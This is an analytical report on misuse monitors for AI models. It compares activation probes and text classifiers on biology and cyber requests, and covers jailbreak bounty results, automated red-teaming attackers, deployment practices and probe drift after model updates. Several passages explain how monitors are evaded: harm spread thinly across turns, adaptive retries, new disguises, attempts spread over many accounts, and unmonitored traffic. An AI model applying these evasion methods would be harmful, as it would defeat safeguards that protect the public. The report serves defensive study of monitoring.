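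Long sessions with an AI agent are a more natural test because nobody pads them to hide a request. Alfano and colleagues ran their recurrent cyber probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. The probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. An attention probe flagged 1.62%. Three text monitors flagged at most 0.09%, but they judged each session as a whole and had their own thresholds.

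On synthetic conversations, both the probes and the text monitors got worse at detecting harm as more text came before the chunk they were judging, although the recurrent probe scored highest throughout. Length may not fully explain the decline, because long conversations also differed in content. Only 29 conversations had at least 128,000 tokens before a chunk, so the results for the longest sessions are imprecise.

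### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Better pooling helped much less against multi-turn attacks. Google's selected probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34%. Each message in these conversations may look reasonable, and the harm comes from where the conversation is heading rather than from one obvious request buried in irrelevant text.

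A probe can in principle detect an attack spread over several messages, since later activations reflect earlier messages. In practice, the Google researchers found no setting that kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks, but it flagged 46 of what appear to be 61 harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Flash missed about half as many attacks as the selected probe but flagged 12 of the harmless conversations, compared with the probe's seven. Some of the selected probe's misses resulted from the researchers' choice of thresholds, which put much more weight on avoiding false alarms.

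Alfano and colleagues illustrate what context can add with a synthetic session in which a user asked the model to overwrite a company's financial records and described the job as routine clean-up. The recurrent probe flagged both the request and the model's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3, which also had the preceding text, flagged neither. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a probe catches what a text monitor misses.

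The only multi-turn result from biology is for a text classifier, BioSafe-Guard, which Quan and colleagues tested on attempts to obtain toxic protein designs over several turns. It classified each turn without access to earlier ones. It flagged 51.1% of the attempts at the first turn and had flagged 97.8% at least once by the third.

The later turns were probably more explicit, since extra chances to flag a request don't fully explain the rise. If every turn had an independent 51.1% chance of being flagged, the total after three turns would be only about 88%. Checking every turn also adds false alarms.

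The high total also depends on at least one turn looking harmful by itself. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could spread harmful content across turns so thinly that each one stays below the threshold, and they leave monitoring whole conversations to future work. A recurrent probe like the one for cyber misuse could plausibly do this if it were retrained for biology.

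## How well do monitors withstand deliberate attack?

Every monitor in the published tests has missed some attacks. Anthropic's probe-based system has the best record against human attackers on CBRN questions, with one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. But one failure is too few to show that the system is stronger than the ones it replaced. Automated attackers have since outperformed people at getting past biology safeguards, and they take a day or two instead of weeks.

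### Why recorded attacks flatter a monitor

The easiest way to test a monitor is to run it on a fixed set of old attacks and count how many it flags. However, the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to respond to the new monitor. A real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, changing the prompt after being blocked and trying again.

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries, because even an attacker who learns nothing can succeed by persisting. If a monitor stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who learn from their failures do better. Alfano and colleagues ran their own automated attacker against Beam while holding Beam's defences fixed, and the attacker achieved half of 100 harmful cyber objectives within 30 queries each and 84% within 256.

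Developers can also accidentally tune a monitor to a fixed test. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend adding regular human red-teaming.

Results from outside biology show that classifiers can improve much more against replayed attacks than against an attacker that adapts. In November 2026 Anthropic described Anvil, an automated attacker built on Claude, which it had used to improve the classifiers that stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026). The share of replayed attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a 79-fold improvement. When Anvil could adapt, the number of requests it needed for half its sessions to succeed rose only about threefold, from 2,631 to 9,003 on one model and from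 1,254 to 3,764 on another.

The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because a miss rate and a request count measure different things. In real traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, but Anthropic says that other protections changed in the same period.

### Known jailbreaks and new ones

Google's cyber experiments included attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten in new disguises, as well as attacks built with publicly known jailbreaks. The probes were not trained on either set. The table shows how many attacks each monitor in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* missed, and how many harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity it flagged.

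| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 6.56% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Attention-trained probe, scored by maximum | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |
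| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 13.11% |

The selected probe looks much safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the public collection of known jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many of the new disguises. A developer who tested only on the public collection would have wrongly concluded that the probe withstands attack better.

The selected probe also missed fewer jailbroken requests than plain ones, which is odd because a jailbreak is supposed to hide the request. The known jailbreaks may look so unlike normal text that they raise the probe's score. If so, its low miss rate on them is weak evidence that it would catch a request disguised in natural-sounding text.

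Only the probe scored by its maximum did well on both sets, but it flagged 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations and 44% of the harmless long prompts, too many for any developer to use it to block people.

Google calls the newly disguised set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini wrote each disguise in a single attempt, without seeing any monitor's output. The researchers had first built a version that gave the attacking model feedback over several rounds, and found that it was not significantly better. The 42.46% miss rate is therefore for new attacks, and an attacker who targeted the probe itself could presumably evade it more often.

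### A replay against the Reflection AI probe

Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber probe on attacks by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam's existing safeguards, and 8.27% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attempts with the probe running at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. Only 0.56% of all attempts both succeeded and went unflagged.

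The probe caught about 93% of the attacks that had worked, most of them before the answer began. But Alfano and colleagues point out that Shade got no feedback from the probe. The probe was also trained on other conversations supplied by Gray Swan, so its training data may have included similar styles of attack.

The remaining successes covered 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade was trying to produce, down from 77 before monitoring. In the replay, no attempt at the other 72 succeeded without being flagged. If Shade made about the same number of attempts at each behaviour, the unflagged success rate on the 16 was about 3%, which is higher than the average over all 88. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 22 tries for an even chance of success.

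### Anthropic's bounties on CBRN questions

The best evidence from live attackers comes from tests of the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic gave participants access to a guarded model and eight CBRN questions, and offered up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a single prompting strategy that worked on all eight. Payment rose with the number of questions answered.

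Language models graded the answers. For each question, they wrote a rubric based on answers from a model without safeguards, then counted how many of the rubric's points a participant's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answer from the model without safeguards. An attack that passed on six or more of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

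Under the grading instructions that Sharma and colleagues published, graders check whether an answer covers the rubric's topics, uses the key terms in the right context and offers concrete steps, but they don't have to check that the steps would work. A fluent but wrong answer could therefore pass, which would make the monitors look weaker than they are.

Attacks that get past a monitor often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate-level science test under two attacks of the kind that had beaten their older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Each question had four options, so the first attack left the model little better than guessing, while the second preserved about half its advantage over guessing. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers even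 less.

These are the results for the four systems. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 1 |
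| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0 |

### How much one failure can show

The probe-based system has the lowest rate, but the interval around it is very wide. If serious failures occur at random with an average of λ per campaign, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). The 95% interval runs from the λ that makes the first chance 2.5% to the λ that makes the second 2.5%:

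1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.025

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57

Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives a rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower, and the range includes the oldest system's rate of 0.0187. If the new system were as weak as the oldest, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. If the campaign had still found only one, it would have needed about 300,000 queries for its interval to exclude the oldest system's rate.

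Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every query as independent. A participant develops one attack over hundreds or thousands of related queries, and one talented person can find several vulnerabilities.

Pooling the three newer systems gives a somewhat firmer result. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If all the systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen about 4% of the time. All three newer systems judge the response together with the prompt, so this is moderate evidence that doing so helps, but it isn't evidence for the probe, which only one of them has.

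Time to discovery is no better as a measure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that the fastest attack on the probe-based system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest on any other system. But that was the only attack found on this system, and the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack. Attacks on the cascade of two text classifiers took 33 hours on average, so the probe-based system did slightly worse by that measure.

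### What changed between the campaigns

The four campaigns differed in which model was being guarded. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe-based system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

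Anthropic also changed the rules before the last two campaigns. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. Practice material and bigger prizes should help attackers, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are. Free queries could make them look stronger, since people who don't pay for attempts may make more careless ones, which lower the rate per thousand queries.

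The cascade and the probe-based system were both tested under the revised rules, so comparing them comes closest to a fair test of adding a probe. At the cascade's rate, the 198,000 queries to the probe-based system would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and Anthropic found one. If the probe made no difference, one or fewer would be found about half the time.

The fact that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the probe-based system is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the cascade either, in almost three times as many queries, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. If the probe-based system were as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the oldest system, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries.

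Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that probes are "harder to fool" than monitors that read text, because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. That may be true of attackers who see only whether a request went through, but Anthropic reports no test in which participants attacked the probe alone rather than the complete system. Attackers who can optimise directly against a probe can defeat it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

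### Automated attackers

Bounty hunters may be weaker than the attackers a developer will eventually face. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, a red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the company counted the goal as met on 6 October 2026.

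The test used eight biological-weapons challenges from the bounty programme and three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had run in production. Within 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched the best submission in the other. By contrast, testers in one bounty on the biology classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more, 智东西 reports.

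Anvil also produced three universal jailbreaks that were more serious than the two best human candidates, both on average and in the worst case. However, a developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed some of the strategies that people found. When Anthropic sorted samples of the attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared in both sets, 6 only in Anvil's and 18 only in the human set. The strategies that only people found had a lower median score (0.38, compared with 0.65 for Anvil's own).

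Anthropic ran and graded this comparison itself, and Radar Digital notes that nobody has validated it independently. Anvil may also have had an advantage over outside attackers, because it can check the classifiers' scores with a tool that the company's earlier automated attacker lacked. Neither report says whether any of the three classifier generations included a probe, so we can't tell from this result which kind of monitor withstands attack better.

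An outsider would find it hard to copy Anvil using Claude. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, those safeguards blocked 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. But Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger model, so the threat will probably grow as capable models without such safeguards become available.

Anvil's cyber results suggest that a monitor can make an attacker easier to notice even when it can't stop the attack. The attacker got through in all 24 combinations of task and guarded model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success. But it needed up to 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on as with them off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. An account that sends thousands of messages, many of them blocked, is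 much easier to notice than one that sends a hundred. This helps only if someone looks at accounts as well as single messages, and if the attacker doesn't spread the work over many accounts.

### What a fair adversarial test requires

To find out whether probes or text classifiers resist attack better, a developer would have to have attackers try to defeat each one alone and the two combined. All three tests should use the same model, questions and rewards, and the developer should assign attackers to them at random. Nobody appears to have published such a test for biology.

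The monitors would also need equal false-positive rates, measured on harmless biology as well as ordinary chat. Otherwise the strictest monitor will look the most robust, as in Google's 0.8% result.

Test reports should state what access the attackers had, because someone who sees only refusals faces a harder task than someone who sees the monitor's scores, and results for one don't carry over to the other. Government testers can represent a stronger class of attacker than the public. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave two government institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. Both institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked versions of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the paper doesn't report the results of their attacks separately.

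The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. Suppose a new monitor halves the cascade's rate of 0.0088 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A developer would need about 5 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Participants in the campaign against the probe-based system made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, human testers would need roughly 45,000 hours per system.

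Automated attackers make tests of that size more feasible. Developers can also learn more from each attempt by recording how serious each answer is, or how many requests an attacker needs for a first success, instead of waiting for a rare attack that works on six of eight questions. Anthropic cut one such evaluation from about a day to three hours by starting Anvil from 79 combinations of task and known strategy, and the shorter evaluation still ranked the classifier versions in the same order.

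Finally, the attackers should target the complete service. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks that a more accurate probe or classifier would not have prevented.

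## How do AI developers use these monitors?

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a probe that screens real traffic for help with biological weapons. Google runs probes in Gemini, but its published evidence for them concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own AI agents, but for biology it has used a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. All these monitors screen only the traffic that reaches them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 contractors had used its models for eleven months without the biology classifiers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without the monitors.

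### Anthropic

The probe-based CBRN system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have blocked anyone during the month for which results exist. Anthropic calls that month a "deployment", but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call it a shadow deployment, which would have blocked nobody. Their description is more specific and probably right.

Anthropic has probably since deployed the system, or something close to it. The company describes the design as "production-grade", and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of new research, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. Neither source makes clear which Claude models the probe now protects.

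Users have noticed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 much more. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help, so Anthropic originally blocked a broad range of biology requests. Anthropic describes the classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect when someone asks for a restricted task or when the model produces harmful output. That sounds more like text classifiers than a probe that takes a weighted sum of Fable's own activations, but such a probe could still be screening traffic for them. Fable's refusal rates are therefore poor evidence for or against either kind of monitor.

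Anthropic blocks more biology requests on its more capable models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says a model meets the CB-1 threshold if it could give a person with only basic technical knowledge substantial help in making a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in September and October 2026 and treats all three as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2.

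Their safeguards still differ. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same protections as the older Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit dual-use biology research. Anthropic rates it well above the other two at the expert work that new weapons would require. Two scientists could ask the same virology question and be treated differently because they chose different models.

Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5 uses "the same automated filters" as Opus 5. A probe trained on Opus 5 would not work on Sonnet 5.5, whose activations are different, so the filters may process text, or Anthropic may have trained a new probe under the same policy.

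### Google and OpenAI

Google says its research on probes informed the misuse monitors it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested those probes on cyberattack requests, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to biology. A probe that reads Gemini's activations could be trained similarly on biology data, but the harmless examples would have to include vaccine research and toxicology instead of security work, and the probe would need its own thresholds.

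OpenAI's biology system first uses a topical classifier, which checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, the conversation goes to a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before giving a verdict.

OpenAI has also built a probe for detecting misuse. Alfano and colleagues, citing Makelov and colleagues (2026), describe it as a small neural network on each token's activations, followed by attention weights with a decay. Its design is closer to Google's attention probe than to Anthropic's weighted sum.

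OpenAI's clearest practical use of probes is to detect unauthorised behaviour by AI agents inside the company, rather than biology requests. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes as the bottom layer. Above them are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what these find. OpenAI can evidently run probes on its most advanced models, so engineering is unlikely to stop it from using them for biology. But internal traffic is easier to monitor than a public service, because few of the people involved are trying to get past the monitor.

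### Smaller developers

Reflection AI has published more engineering detail than the larger companies. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for running their cyber probe in SGLang and vLLM. They got their results from recorded conversations and benchmark workloads, not by blocking live users, and they leave biological weapons to future work.

In October 2026, Goodfire built cyber monitors for Kimi K3, a model developed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside company can build a probe for a model whose weights are public, but not for Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the activations.

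### What follows a flag

When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic sets out what happens for each kind of request:

| Reason for the block | Model that answers instead | Does the user pay if the block comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Yes |
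| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |

Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic by default. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation. One false alarm can therefore affect the rest of a biologist's session. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

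Developers who reach Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and no answer. Even when the fallback works, it can be hard to tell which model produced an answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time. A scientist running a long automated analysis could have the same trouble.

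The fallback model has its own safeguards, so a dangerous request that Fable's classifiers catch has to get past a second set of safeguards before it gets an answer. A harmless question from a student will usually pass this second check. Flagged cyber requests still go to the older Opus 4.8, perhaps because Anthropic considers Opus 5 too capable at hacking to handle them.

Anthropic charges users for blocked biology requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charges add up for an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but a researcher who triggers a false alarm usually pays for only one or two. The company says it charges only in the categories where false positives are rarest. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the prompt and whatever the model had already written.

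Developers sometimes act after a conversation ends. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, which gives it time to look for patterns that no single message reveals. A weapons project that took months would last longer than that, so reviewers would have to notice it early or keep flagged conversations longer.

Anthropic can also act against the people behind the requests. Between December 2025 and August 2026, its threat intelligence team looked for misuse in seven areas, including biology. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity it found, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Acting against an account hinders a persistent attacker more than refusing a request does, but it also harms an innocent scientist much more if it is a mistake.

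Companies can also loosen the monitors for people they have vetted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The listed models don't include Fable. Security professionals can apply to a separate programme for fewer cyber restrictions on Opus.

### Eleven months without classifiers

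These responses help only if the monitor is running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that, between May 2025 and April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons covered none of the traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

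Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of these checks could not have stopped even a CB-1-level attacker.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. A better monitor would not have helped, because the same setting would have disabled a probe, a text classifier or both.

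To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

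The result is more reassuring about the 62 than about the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Anthropic thinks that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The review's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to mark.

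Checking past exchanges is easier with a text monitor than with a probe. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could have any model read them later. A probe needs activations, which the system normally discards, so Anthropic would have had to rerun the original models on 133 million exchanges to use one.

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a second incident involving the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biology classifiers that block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

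The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk in its previous risk report, from February. Anthropic now believes that other gaps of this kind are more likely.

Other developers may have gaps too. OpenAI described its monitoring coverage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, which leaves some uses unmonitored. A detection rate measured in the laboratory applies only to monitored traffic. If 2% of a company's traffic bypasses a monitor that catches 95% of attacks, and attacks are spread evenly across all traffic, the company catches 93.1% of them. It catches a smaller share if attackers find the unmonitored traffic and concentrate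 their attacks there.

### When the model changes

A probe can also become unreliable when developers update the model, because it fits only the version whose activations it learned from. The probe still produces scores after the update, so nobody will notice the problem without testing the probe again.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. The probes were trained on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts. Probes at six layers, with five training runs each, gave 2,520 comparisons.

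Some of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
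| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to keep a model's behaviour the same, and it seems to leave the activations mostly unchanged too. Merging the LoRA additions into the weights made almost no difference, so fine-tuning's damage comes from the training itself, not from how the developer runs the updated model.

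The probes also differed a great deal from one another. These figures cover all the updates together, so the typical loss after fine-tuning alone is probably larger:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false positives | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
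| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, which most developers would probably accept, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. A monitor that blocks biology requests has to work at even lower false-positive rates.

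None of the four probes was for biology, and it's hard to say which of them a biology probe would resemble. Duan suggests that narrow distinctions, such as whether a text contains someone's personal details, are more fragile than broad ones such as harmfulness. Separating vaccine research from weapons work is a narrow distinction, but the most stable probe also had to separate requests that looked alike, so narrowness can't fully explain why some probes are more fragile than others.

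Fine-tuning a model doesn't always stop a probe from working. The probe that He and colleagues built for Llama 3.1 still detected harmful requests after they fine-tuned the model to read encoded text. A developer would have to measure the effect of each fine-tuning run.

### Repairing an outdated probe

Most of the information a probe needs seems to survive fine-tuning. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Developers can also repair a probe without the labelled examples that retraining needs. They run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations.

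Suppose a probe has weights of 1 and −1, and a harmful prompt produces the activations (3, 1) before a model update. The logit is 3 − 1 = 2. If the update swaps the two numbers, the same prompt produces (1, 3) and a logit of −2, so the probe scores it as harmless. A map that swaps the numbers back restores the logit to 2. Real updates change thousands of numbers in more complicated ways, but the principle is the same.

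Duan tried this on 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and the map repaired the other 111. For harmful prompts, the best repaired probes reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. But Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if the probe regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. A biology monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 would be useless, so developers would have to check the repaired probe's detection rate at the threshold they will use.

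Companies that maintain many probes may not have time to test them all after each update. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. When 30% of the cases could be rechecked, the program's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than simpler methods did.

These repairs depend on the old and new models having the same architecture. A new generation of models may have a different number of layers or more activations per layer, in which case training a new probe is safer. Anthropic released three models in September and October 2026 alone. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has a harder problem, because each customer's version may need its own check.

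### When anyone can download the model

Monitors run in the software around a language model, so whoever controls that software decides whether to use them. The developer or a cloud company working with it controls the software for Claude or Gemini, but anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and make that decision themselves.

There can be little time to react before a model's weights are published, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, both government institutes, published this assessment on 23 July, four days before the planned deadline. In *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026), which reports on the assessment, Callahan writes that the model's safeguards failed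 in cyber tests and that people who host it themselves have none of the protections on Moonshot's own service.

A company that runs its own model can retrain a weak classifier and protect every user at once, but it can't do that for copies of the weights on other people's computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If biology follows a similar pattern, monitors on closed models would delay access to a new capability by months rather than years.

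Open weights make it easier for responsible hosts to add a probe. Goodfire added one to Kimi K3, and a company that offers an open model to its customers could do the same for biology. It could also test the probe on its own traffic without the developer's permission.

Closed models can add to the risk from open models even when the closed models' monitors work as intended. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from closed models with safeguards. The training narrowed the gap in harmful capability by up to 71%. Each answer was harmless by itself, so a probe or text classifier that checks each exchange separately would have had no basis for blocking it.
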